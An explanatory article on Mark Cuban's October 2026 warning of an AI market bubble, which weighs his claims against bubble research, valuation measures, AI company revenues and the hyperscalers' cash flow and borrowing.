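# Mark Cuban's October 2026 warning of an AI market bubble

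## What Mark Cuban said and how his view changed

In a podcast interview released on 26 October 2026, the American investor Mark Cuban said that "we're in a bubble", referring to the share prices of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the sums those companies borrow and spend. A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what later earnings can justify, kept going by the expectation of further rises. When there are no more buyers willing to pay a higher price, the price falls back towards what the asset can earn, and whoever holds it then takes the loss.

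Most of the spending goes on data centres, large buildings full of computer chips with the power and cooling to run them day and night. They provide compute, the processing capacity that companies need to train and run AI models. Training a model takes a lot of compute over weeks or months, and answering users' questions uses additional compute every day afterwards. The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies that build AI data centres: Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia is their main chip supplier. AI laboratories such as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, use much of the compute.

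Cuban worries mostly about how companies are paying for AI, though he does not doubt that the technology is useful. Meta alone expects capital spending of between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, according to Xaman (2026) in *Who Pays for the AI Bubble?*, a newsletter essay published the day after the interview. Capital spending is money that goes into long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power connections.

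### The interview of 26 October 2026

Cuban was a guest on *The Diary of a CEO*, the podcast of the entrepreneur and investor Steven Bartlett. It is a large platform, and Bartlett expects $60 million in revenue this year, as Sataua reported in *Steven Bartlett started 'The Diary of a CEO' with a $100 microphone* (2026). The episode, "The Next Market Crash Is Where The Real Money Is Made!", runs for an hour and 32 minutes, according to *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, Black Country Radio's listing of the show. Cuban discussed the bubble among many other subjects, including sales, healthcare and the get-rich-quick schemes that his 17-year-old son finds online.

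Cuban's words on the bubble come from press reports that quote parts of his conversation with Bartlett. *Mark Cuban Warns Hyperscaler Borrowing Could Create A "Debt Bubble"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gives the fullest account. "We literally could get into a debt bubble in the United States of America," Cuban said. He said the hyperscalers "are borrowing more than they're making". He praised Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but said the company was in effect "subsidizing half the industry", referring to its investments in its own customers. He also said, "I am the biggest proponent of AI that there is." The phrase "we're in a bubble" appears in Xaman's essay and in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says 'We're in a Bubble'* (2026).

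Cuban used "bubble" for two things, with different degrees of confidence. He said flatly that "we're in a bubble" now, which IBTimes UK took to be about share prices. He said only that a debt bubble "could" happen, and Tiarsmith rightly calls "could" the word that matters most.

When a share price collapses, shareholders lose money, but much of the damage can stop with them. If a borrower cannot repay a loan, the lender, often a bank, an insurer or a pension fund, takes the loss and then lends less to everyone else. Trouble at a few technology companies could spread to a whole country's economy in this way.

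### What "borrowing more than they're making" could mean

Two measures of cash help explain Cuban's remark about the hyperscalers. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its operations, before capital spending. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending, and the company can use it to repay debt, return money to shareholders or build up savings. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to cover the shortfall by drawing on savings, selling new shares or borrowing.

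Cuban singled out Meta. Xaman reports that in the third quarter of 2026, the company had capital spending of $34.9 billion and free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion. Adding the two gives an operating cash flow of about $32.8 billion, so Meta's capital spending slightly exceeded the cash its operations generated.

Whether Cuban's sentence is true of such a company depends on what "making" means, and his words fit three readings. If it means free cash flow, borrowing a single dollar that quarter would have been enough to make him right about Meta. That is a mild claim, roughly that the company can no longer pay for its building programme with its own money. If it means operating cash flow, Meta would have had to borrow more than $32.8 billion in the same three months, which would describe a company in much more serious financial trouble. "Making" could also mean accounting profit, which differs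 from both because companies spread the cost of a chip over several years when they calculate profit, while the cash leaves at once.

### Why he brought in government debt

The rest of the argument concerns interest rates. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The issuer, a company or government, borrows money, pays interest at fixed intervals, and repays the full sum on a set date. A bond's yield is the yearly return it pays at its current price. A bond that pays $5 a year and sells for $100 yields 5%. If demand falls and the price drops to $83, the same $5 is a yield of about 6%, ignoring the gain when the issuer repays the full $100. The issuer will then have to offer about 6% on its next bond to attract buyers.

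Cuban argued, roughly, that the US government and the hyperscalers are competing for money from many of the same lenders. The government sells bonds to cover its deficit, the gap between what it spends and what it collects in tax, and "our deficit keeps on rising", as he put it. The hyperscalers are now selling large amounts of bonds as well. With more borrowers after the same money, lenders can ask for higher yields, and some borrowers will no longer be able to afford to borrow. Economists call this crowding out. "Something gets crowded out," Cuban said in the passage that Xaman quotes. "I don't know which or what."

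"Now the 10-year is like 5.2%," Cuban said, referring to the yield on ten-year US government bonds, which lenders use as a benchmark for many other loans. He added that the country pays $1 trillion a year in interest. Both figures are about right. Xaman puts the ten-year yield above 5% in October and cites a Congressional Budget Office forecast that federal interest costs will reach $1.0 trillion in 2026, more than 18% of federal revenue.

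Cuban then imagined yields of 6%, 8% or 10%, at which point "something's got to give". A jump to 8% would raise the government's interest bill gradually over several years, because bonds already sold keep paying their old rate. The government would pay the new rate only on new borrowing and on bonds it sells to replace those falling due. The same applies to any fixed-rate bonds the hyperscalers have already sold, although a company in the middle of a building programme still has a lot to borrow. On $10 billion of new bonds, paying 8% instead of 5% would add $300 million a year in interest.

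Cuban also cited Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, who writes about how countries get into trouble with debt. According to Cuban, Dalio thinks "we've already crossed the curve", presumably the point past which a country's debts grow faster than its means of paying them. This would be worrying if true, with or without AI, but it is an opinion about government finance and does not show that AI shares cost too much.

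### Speculation, data centres and timing

Three more of Cuban's points are available only in paraphrase. IBTimes UK reports that he pointed to speculative trading, that he thought gains in efficiency could leave some data centres underused, and that he did not know when the bubble might burst. Cuban may have been more or less guarded than this summary. His exact words matter most for speculative trading, which could mean ordinary people buying AI shares on a tip, professionals making large bets with borrowed money, or both. Evidence of one would not confirm the other. The point about data centres is clearer because IBTimes UK explains the mechanism. As AI improved, it would need less compute for the same work, and expensive buildings would lose value.

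The reports agree on timing. Tiarsmith also notes that Cuban did not say when a debt bubble would form, or whether one would. The market was not crashing when the episode came out. Nvidia shares closed at $215.38 on 28 October, down 5.89% over the month but up 15.76% since the start of the year.

Cuban advised listeners to keep some of their money in cash, according to Money Talks News' *Mark Cuban Says Keep Cash Ready for the Next Market Turn* (2026), which relies on a report by TheStreet. He said the market will eventually turn and the real gains will go to people who are ready to buy when it does. This approach assumes a crash will come but doesn't require knowing when. As an example, Cuban said he bought heavily as prices fell at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

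### Who Mark Cuban is

The press listens to Cuban about an AI bubble largely because he made his first fortune by selling a company near the top of the last great technology bubble. He grew up without money. His father worked in car upholstery and, by Cuban's account, never earned more than $40,000 a year. At 12, Cuban bought boxes of garbage bags for $3 and sold them door to door for $6. After a Dallas software shop fired him, he started a computer company, MicroSolutions. Xaman says it sold for about $5 million and that Cuban kept $2 million. Masters of Scale's *Mark Cuban's investment strategy in the world of AI* gives the 1990 sale price as $2 million, which looks like Cuban's share rather than the full price.

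His next big company was Broadcast.com, which carried audio and video over the internet. Yahoo, then one of the most valuable internet companies, bought it for $5.7 billion in April 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, when investors bid up the shares of almost anything connected with the internet. Those shares began to fall in March 2000. Yahoo had paid in its own shares, but Cuban kept his fortune because he had protected them against a fall in price.

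Cuban bought the Dallas Mavericks basketball team for $285 million in 2000, and the team won the championship in 2011. He became widely known as an investor on the television programme *Shark Tank*, and in 2022 he cofounded Cost Plus Drugs, which sells cheaper medicines (Fortune, 2025). Fortune's *Mark Cuban*, the magazine's running page of stories about him, puts his wealth at $10 billion in October 2026 and his gain from the Mavericks at $4.3 billion.

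He has money in AI too. His reported holdings include Synthesia, which makes videos with computer-generated presenters; Lovable, whose product writes software from plain-language instructions; and AMI, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta. A crash would reduce the value of those stakes, but it would also let him buy other assets cheaply with any cash he has set aside, so it is hard to infer his motives from his investments.

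Xaman gives the Yahoo deal too much weight when it says Cuban "isn't guessing" because he has sold into a bubble before. The deal shows that he got one very large decision right and knows what a bubble feels like from the inside, but plenty of people have called one crash correctly and then predicted several that never came. His statements about this boom while it was happening are a better basis for judging him.

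### His statements from February 2024 to August 2026

In February 2024, a little over a year after the release of ChatGPT, Cuban said that there was no tech bubble. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, was at about 5,000 points that month. By the end of October 2026 it was above 7,700. Anyone who had sold that February for fear of a bubble would have missed a rise of more than half, so on the evidence to date his advice was sound. (A deep enough fall could still change that.)

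By December 2025, Cuban saw a bubble, but only in the competition between AI models, as he told the business podcast Masters of Scale. Suppose five companies are each spending heavily to build the leading model, and investors value each as though it had a good chance of winning. If the market has room for only one or two winners, the five valuations together are too high, even if AI succeeds. Someone who holds this view can still invest in other parts of AI, and the same interview included a segment on why the biggest opportunities may lie beyond chatbots.

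In April 2026 he was blunter. "They're shitting away the money at scale," he said of OpenAI on the *Big Technology Podcast*, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Mark Cuban*. The episode's title gives the sum as $1 trillion. He added that "if you don't go all in like that, you can't keep on raising money". By this account, investors wanted to see enormous ambition before they would put in more, so the spending helped OpenAI raise money for further spending. This comes close to the second half of the definition of a bubble, in which the expectation of more keeps it going. He was still just as keen on the technology, and predicted in the same conversation that companies that failed to master AI would not survive.

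Cuban discussed the bubble at length on 20 July 2026, on the investors' podcast *All-In*. He said that it was not the traditional dot-com bubble, because ordinary people were not buying in. In 1999 ordinary people had bought shares in young internet companies with little or no profit, and they lost their savings when those companies failed. In 2026 many of the most expensive AI companies were still private, and most people could not buy their shares directly. The losses would therefore fall on venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, and on other private funds. According to the episode summary in All-In's *Mark Cuban on the AI Bubble* (2026), he argued that the bubble would mostly "wipe out" these funds and spare retail investors, the people who invest for themselves.

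Cuban compared the building boom with dark fibre. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed, and much of it stayed dark, meaning it carried no signal.

On the *All-In* episode, Cuban also said that start-ups in investors' portfolios should go public now so that they would have a currency for acquisitions. A listed company can pay for other companies in its own shares, and the higher its share price, the fewer shares it has to hand over. Yahoo bought Broadcast.com this way. Cuban's advice fits poorly with his other remarks, because a company that goes public sells its shares to the public. If many AI start-ups took the advice, ordinary people would end up holding the assets that Cuban said they were lucky not to own.

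Eight days later, on 28 July, he wrote on X that Nvidia was "funding everyone and anyone". AI shares had fallen sharply the day before on reports that Nvidia planned to finance a $250 billion building programme for OpenAI, according to a headline that Tiarsmith links to. In August he posted the phrase "chips as an asset class" without explaining it. An asset class is a category of investment, such as shares, bonds or property, so the phrase suggests that investors will own AI chips for the rent they bring in, or lend against them. According to Tiarsmith's *Mark Cuban Makes Cryptic Prediction About "Chips As An Asset Class"* (2026), some took the post as a tip to buy and others as a warning that a bubble was already forming. The post is too vague to be evidence that he held either view.

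### What changed between July and October

The biggest change is in who would be hurt. In July it was professional investors in private funds, who take large risks for a living and can mostly afford to lose. In October Cuban described a debt bubble across the whole United States, with the government and the hyperscalers borrowing from the same lenders. Assessing this much larger claim requires evidence about who has lent to whom and whether the borrowers can keep paying if yields rise, whereas the July claim depends on what private AI companies are worth.

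Cuban may also have changed his view of the public's role. In July he said ordinary people were not buying in, and by October he was pointing to speculative trading. However, the October remark is known only from IBTimes UK's paraphrase, and the two statements do not conflict if he meant professional traders.

Events between the two episodes could explain a change of mind. The news about Nvidia and OpenAI broke a week after the *All-In* episode, and by October the ten-year yield was above 5%. The episodes were released 14 weeks apart but may have been recorded closer together, since *The Diary of a CEO* does not always release interviews right away. One that it released on 2 November was recorded in September.

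Other parts of his view hardly changed. He had been complaining about Nvidia's support for the industry since late July, and "subsidizing half the industry" makes the same point as "funding everyone and anyone". The underused data centres he mentioned in October resemble the dark fibre he mentioned in July, but the cause is different. The cable companies had overestimated demand, whereas Cuban now expects better technology to do the same work with less.

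His opinion of AI itself did not change. In April he said that AI is not smart but is "having a major impact", and in October he told Bartlett that he would sooner trust a guide dog than an AI to get him across a busy junction. He also described using AI agents to track the lawsuits and bids of competing healthcare companies. These views are consistent with his warning about a bubble, because companies can go bankrupt building useful technology. Several of the companies that laid the fibre did so in the early 2000s, and their cables carried internet traffic for the next two decades under new owners who had bought them cheaply.

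## How to test whether the AI market is a bubble

Economists disagree about what counts as a bubble. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) quotes a demanding definition from the Nobel lecture of Eugene Fama, who won the prize in 2013 for work on how markets set prices. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". A crash alone doesn't meet that standard, because prices can halve on bad news that nobody could have foreseen, and the people who paid the old price may have been sensible. Someone has to predict the fall beforehand, using a rule that also works on other booms, and Fama doesn't think anyone has found one.

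*Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), by the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, builds on the work of the economist Hyman Minsky to describe how a bubble develops. It starts when something new, often a technology, makes one part of the economy more profitable. Lenders finance whoever is building it, the borrowed money pushes prices up, and the higher prices make the loans look safe, so lenders offer more. Euphoria follows, as people buy because they have watched others get rich. Distress begins once some borrowers can't pay and lenders want their money back, which forces sales and drives prices down.

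Minsky sorted borrowers by whether their income covers everything they owe, only the interest, or not even the interest. Borrowers in the last group can carry on only while prices rise or new loans arrive, and Minsky argued that they become more common the longer a boom lasts. On this account, an observer can recognise a bubble from how people finance their purchases, without knowing when it will end.

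In everyday use, a market is a bubble if companies will earn too little to justify current prices and investors are buying because they expect to sell to a later buyer. If AI companies go on to earn enough, today's prices were fair, although the heavy borrowing was risky. If they earn too little but investors weren't counting on a later buyer, the investors made an ordinary mistake. Testing Cuban's claim therefore requires evidence about earnings, drawn from share prices, revenue and future use of data centres. It also requires evidence about what is holding prices up, drawn from borrowing, suppliers' payments to their own customers and how people trade the shares.

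### What happened after 40 earlier booms

Greenwood and colleagues tested Fama's claim on US share prices going back to 1926. They sorted companies into 48 industries and counted a run-up when an industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years, both outright and after subtracting the whole market's return. The shares also had to be up at least 50% over five years, so that a recovery from a slump wouldn't count. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the next two years.

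They found 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012, of which 21 (53%) crashed. In an ordinary two-year period, an industry's chance of crashing was 14%. Industries that had risen more steeply crashed more often, with crashes in 12 of the 15 that had gone up by at least 150%. The crash rate after run-ups was similar in other countries (53 of 107), although crashes were also more common there in ordinary two-year periods (24%).

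Crashes were therefore partly predictable, but Fama was right that poor average returns were not. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over the two years after the run-up, and the other 19 gained 46%, so the average return across all 40 was about zero. The whole market also returned about zero over the same periods, so an investor who sold every industry that had doubled and bought the wider market would, on average, have gained nothing by switching. Holding cash would have returned about 10 percentage points more than either, though with so few cases the gap could easily be chance.

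Anyone who bet on a fall also risked betting too early. The industries that crashed kept rising for about six months after they first met the definition, gaining another 30%. Computer software qualified in March 1999, went up a further 59% over the next 11 months and then lost more than half its value. Healthcare qualified in April 1978 and didn't fall seriously until 1981, after rising by more than 65% a year.

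The researchers then compared the run-ups that crashed with those that didn't. Crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had accelerated, when many companies were issuing new shares and when the newest companies had gained the most. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in the US data. The rapid growth of AI revenue is therefore weak evidence that AI shares are safe, since revenue had often grown fast in industries that crashed too.

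Quoting 53% as the odds of an AI crash would be a mistake, because several of the 40 cases belong to the same booms. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all appear as crashes from 1928 and 1929, and four technology industries appear from 1999 and 2000. It is also unclear whether AI qualifies as a case. Doubling in two years requires a rise of about 41% a year, but Nvidia's shares gained about 16% in the first ten months of 2026. The largest AI companies make up so much of the US market that subtracting the market's return also subtracts much of their own.

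New shares are plentiful. In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, held the largest initial public offering in history (a company's first sale of shares to the public), as Combs reported in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), which comes to about $94 billion. However, Greenwood and colleagues measured the percentage of companies in an industry that issued stock, so one enormous sale counts the same as a small one.

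### Share prices against profits and the economy

Investors usually judge a share price by the price-to-earnings ratio, which is the price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. At a ratio of 20, a buyer pays $20 for each $1 of current profit. A buyer who pays $60 for the same $1 needs profits to grow a great deal.

By this measure, technology shares did not look unusually expensive in spring 2026. John Higgins, chief markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, found that the ratio for the information technology sector and the other big technology companies had been falling since about October 2025 and was at its lowest since the pandemic, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *One AI bubble has already burst*. The ratio had risen much higher in the dot-com boom. Part of the drop came from software companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow, which had each lost about 30%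 of their value that year because investors feared AI agents would replace their products.

Higgins did not find this conclusive. A low ratio is reassuring only if the profits last, and he suggested that the bubble might be in the earnings themselves, a situation he called "quite rare". He thought profits could fall if demand for AI disappointed or the wider economy weakened.

The accounting would make such a drop worse. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $10 billion of chips that it expects to use for five years. The supplier records $10 billion of revenue at once, while the hyperscaler records $2 billion a year of depreciation, the charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. While spending keeps growing, the two companies' combined profits look better than they will later. If the orders stopped, the supplier would lose the revenue immediately, and the hyperscaler would still have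 years of depreciation to charge.

John Chambers saw this from the supplier's side as head of Cisco, which sold networking equipment to the builders of the internet. He told Brady (2026), in *Cisco's John Chambers lived through the dot-com crash*, that customers in the 1990s faced longer and longer waits for deliveries and held on to their orders, "which can disguise a lot of problems". Cisco's market value fell from $576 billion in March 2000 to about $60 billion in October 2002. The internet did as much for the economy as Cisco's shareholders had hoped, but the company was still worth only around $340 billion in April 2026.

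A broader measure divides the value of all US shares by the country's GDP, the value of everything it produces in a year. The investor Warren Buffett proposed it in 2001 and wrote that buyers were "playing with fire" when the ratio approached 200%. The ratio was 232% in April 2026, according to Brady. *The Buffett indicator is flashing a massive warning* (Peck, 2026) gives a record 238.4% for the second quarter, compared with 209.3% at the previous peak in late 2021. *Buffett Indicator Shows Stock Market is Strongly Overvalued* (Current Market Valuation, 2026) uses a slightly different method and gives 244% for 30 June.

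One reasonable objection to the measure is that US companies sell a lot abroad, while GDP counts only what the country produces at home. Comparing the S&P 500 with world output deals with that, and the resulting ratio of about 60% is also a record. A stronger objection is that profits have grown as a share of GDP. When Buffett wrote, US companies' after-tax profits were between 4% and 6.5% of GDP, and Peck reports that they have just reached a record 13%. Dividing 238 by 13 gives about $18 of share value for each $1 of corporate profit. With profits at 6.5% of GDP, the same share prices would have come to $37 for each $1. (The true figure for listed companies is higher than $18, because the profit total includes unlisted companies.) So most of the case against the alarming headline number depends on profits staying at a record share of the economy, and Higgins doubts that they will.

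Investors can also no longer defend high share prices by pointing to low interest rates, because ten-year government bonds now yield more than 5%. In 2017, when the ratio was also nearing a level considered dangerous, Buffett remained optimistic because rates were low, which makes a company's future profits worth more compared with what bonds pay.

High ratios can last for years, too. The economist Robert Shiller warned about US share prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they fell. The GDP ratio also covers every listed company, so it can't show that AI shares in particular cost too much. Liaquat Ahamed, a historian of financial crises whom Peck interviewed, reads the ratio as a measure of how much harm a fall would do, because people spend more when their shares make them feel rich.

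### How much revenue the data centres need

A more direct check starts from what companies are spending and asks how much customers would have to pay to make it worthwhile:

revenue needed per year = (depreciation + required return) ÷ margin before those costs

The required return is what investors could expect to earn elsewhere at similar risk. The margin is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before depreciation and any return to investors.

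Data centres that cost $100 billion and last five years depreciate by $20 billion a year. Investors who want a 10% return need another $10 billion a year, so the centres have to produce $30 billion a year after running costs. If running costs are half of revenue, customers have to pay $60 billion a year for five years.

This calculation is slightly too strict because it charges 10% on the full $100 billion every year, even after customers have paid back part of it. Treating the money like a mortgage with equal yearly payments lowers the answer to about $53 billion. The other assumptions matter more. The table changes them one at a time and applies the results to Goldman Sachs's estimate of $539 billion in AI capital spending for 2026, which Rogelberg cites.

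| Assumptions | Revenue needed per year on $100 billion | Revenue needed per year on $539 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year life, 10% return, 50% margin | $60 billion | $323 billion |
| Margin of 30% | $100 billion | $539 billion |
| Margin of 70% | $43 billion | $231 billion |
| Return of 15% | $70 billion | $377 billion |
| Three-year life | $87 billion | $467 billion |
| Eight-year life | $45 billion | $243 billion |

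Under the basic assumptions, 2026 spending alone requires about $323 billion of revenue a year. Goldman's spending estimate dates from March, and each $100 billion that companies spend beyond it adds $60 billion to the required annual revenue. Buildings and power connections last much longer than five years, which lowers the requirement, but chips that go out of date early would raise it.

If companies kept investing $539 billion every year, by the fifth year they would need about $1.6 trillion in annual revenue to pay for five years' worth of data centres at once.

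### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly moved in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI's costs were more than twice its revenue. Investors' money has to cover the difference, and some of it pays data centre owners for compute, so part of the apparent demand for data centres depends on investors staying confident in OpenAI.

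Anthropic is in better shape. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an annualized rate of $68 billion. The company had taken in $11.6 billion in the previous three months and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and price cuts and contract discounts offset roughly $600 million of the revenue from extra usage.

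Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to hand over, and it had to record that increase as a loss under accounting rules, although no cash left the company.

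Anthropic's operating result is more informative about the business. It went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change mainly to compute bought on expensive short-term deals, but also to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%.

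Together the two companies bring in about $118 billion a year, a little over a third of the $323 billion. The sum is rough, partly because they count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through partners. If OpenAI did the same, its figure would be nearer $70 billion, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), and the total would be about $138 billion, still well under half of the $323 billion.

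The comparison should also include the extra income other companies earn by using AI in their own businesses. Google, Meta and Microsoft, for example, use their data centres to run search, sell advertising and improve office software. The total should leave out the rent they collect from OpenAI and Anthropic, because some of that money comes from the AI companies' customers, whose payments are already counted, and the rest comes from investors.

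Comparing this year's revenue with this year's spending is also a bit harsh, because many of the data centres are unfinished. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone to cover the $323 billion, their revenue would have to grow to about 2.7 times what it is now. If it doubled each year, that would take about a year and a half, but by then companies would have spent hundreds of billions more, so there would be more to cover. The gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that AI can't pay for itself.

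The 50% margin may be too high here. It has to be the combined margin of the AI company and the data-centre owner, since customers' payments support both. More than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months went on computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and its revenue was $33.2 billion. Compute therefore took at least about 52% of what customers paid, and the data-centre owners had to pay for electricity and staff out of that share.

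Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. It owes $69.8 billion of this by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale. That is enough to pay next year's bill, but it can't pay the later ones without a lot more growth.

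### Griffin's argument and the case for current prices

Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, told a conference in New York on 20 October 2026, six days before Cuban's interview came out, that investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. His main reason was that corporate America had been "very uneven" at getting value out of the models it pays for, as quoted in TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). He added that businesses are looking harder at what they pay OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel's Ken Griffin warns AI is 'almost certainly' in a bubble*. Customers who don't profit from a product eventually buy less of it, and AI companies would then not earn the revenue that investors are paying for.

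Griffin also said that great changes in technology usually come with bubbles, and that the companies that survive lead their markets for decades. He wished he had kept his Amazon shares. That history is a reason to expect a bubble at some point in the AI boom, but it doesn't show that prices are too high now. Griffin's opinion of AI has also changed quickly. In January he called it garbage, and in May he said he was depressed by how much it could do.

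Higgins says people who deny there is a bubble mainly cite the enormous earnings of the biggest listed technology companies. Peck makes a similar point about the whole market, that companies taking a bigger share of the economy should be worth more. The case for current prices is strongest when it includes Anthropic's growth. Its third-quarter figures came out two weeks after Griffin spoke and showed customers paying 47% more than three months earlier, so they can't all have been cutting back. Some may have been trying AI out, though, without having decided whether it was worth the money.

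Anthropic's flotation valued it at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook had similarly valued the company at $1.42 trillion. He thought this could fall to $1.27 trillion if spending on AI resources exceeded $600 billion before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up, which is a surprisingly small reduction for such a bad outcome.

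A simpler calculation shows how much growth the price requires. A mature company whose shares trade at 25 times profit needs a profit of $60 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. At Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15%, that takes $400 billion of annual revenue, almost six times the present rate. If the margin doubled to 30%, $200 billion would be enough, about three times today's rate. Both figures are too low, because the adjusted margin leaves out tax and staff shares, and investors would want some return for the years of waiting. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, so tripling it is easy to imagine, but the company warns in its prospectus that growth won't continue at comparable rates.

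Investors have shown some restraint. EconoTimes reports that the $1.5 trillion was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI has cut the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. Sellers don't usually have to lower their price when a market is fully euphoric. Still, $1.25 trillion is 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. That is a higher multiple than Anthropic's, even though OpenAI is growing more slowly and losing far more money.

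"Almost certainly" is too strong for the evidence on earnings, because a couple more years of fast growth would justify much of the spending and perhaps Anthropic's valuation. OpenAI's valuation is harder to defend. If Anthropic grows by taking OpenAI's customers, only one of the two valuations can be right. Cuban made a similar point in December 2025 about the companies competing to build the best model.

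## Checking the claim that AI companies borrow too much

Readers can check Cuban's statement that the hyperscalers "are borrowing more than they're making" by comparing each company's new debt with its profit. They can also compare its capital spending with its operating cash flow, which shows whether it needs outside money. Most of the hyperscalers published results for the quarter to September 2026 within about a week of the interview.

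### Capital spending against cash from operations

Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. Amazon's cash figures cover twelve months and Oracle's cover its last financial year.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Profit in latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Quarter to September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 26.5 |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 20.7 |
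| Meta | Quarter to September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 9.9 |
| Microsoft | Quarter to September 2026 | – | 45.2 | Above zero | 36.6 |
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | – | – | −23.7 | – |

Four of the five companies spent more than their operations brought in. Cuban singled out Meta, but its shortfall was the smallest of the four. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) gives Meta's operating cash flow directly, which confirms the figure calculated earlier.

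Meta's capital spending figure includes repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like loans. Free cash flow was $784 million in the previous quarter (Meta, 2026), so it has gone from just above zero to just below it. *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (Who Reports Today, 2026) lists a third-quarter profit of $9.9 billion. Profit would have been higher if administrative costs had not jumped to $14.9 billion, more than four times the year before. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to billions of dollars of legal settlements in the third quarter.

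Alphabet's shortfall was its second in a row, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Capital spending more than doubled from a year earlier, while operating cash flow fell by 13%. Some of that fall may reverse, because $17.4 billion went into items such as growing inventory, tax payments and bills that customers had yet to pay. Even if Alphabet got all of it back, a quarter's operating cash flow would be about $59.7 billion, less than the $63 billion to $73 billion it needs to spend in the last three months of 2026 to meet its plan.

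Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in cash but could still report a large profit because it subtracted only $8.4 billion of depreciation. The rest of the cost will reduce profits in later quarters. If everything it bought lasted five years, that one quarter of spending would add about $2.6 billion to depreciation in each of the next 20 quarters.

Amazon had the largest shortfall in dollars. Its free cash flow was $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025 (Amazon, 2026). Over the next twelve months its operating cash flow grew by $37.6 billion, but its capital spending grew by $94.8 billion. It plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That includes robots and satellites as well as data centres. 鲍 (2026) reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that spending will rise significantly again in 2027.

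Microsoft kept its free cash flow positive, unlike its rivals, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). A company can make this figure look better by leasing equipment, since it then pays over several years. Microsoft was leasing less than before, and it still returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide between companies that can pay for their own data centres and those that need investors' money.

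### New debt against profit

Cuban's words were literally true of Alphabet for one quarter, when it sold $28.7 billion of new notes (a kind of bond) and made a profit of $26.5 billion. It also sold $12.4 billion of new shares, bringing the total raised to $41.1 billion. That was more than four times the shortfall, so Alphabet was probably raising money for later spending. Its profit would probably have exceeded the new debt if it hadn't lost $8.7 billion on shares in other companies.

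Meta and Amazon needed less outside money relative to their profits. Meta's shortfall was about a fifth of its quarterly profit, and Amazon's full-year shortfall was about twice what it earned in the latest quarter. Either could have borrowed more than it needed, as Alphabet did, but neither had to borrow more than its profit to keep building. Oracle comes closest to the company Cuban described, because it had to find $23.7 billion in a year and doesn't have a business as profitable as Google's search advertising.

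Cuban's claim is not true of all the hyperscalers, but most of them do spend more than they bring in.

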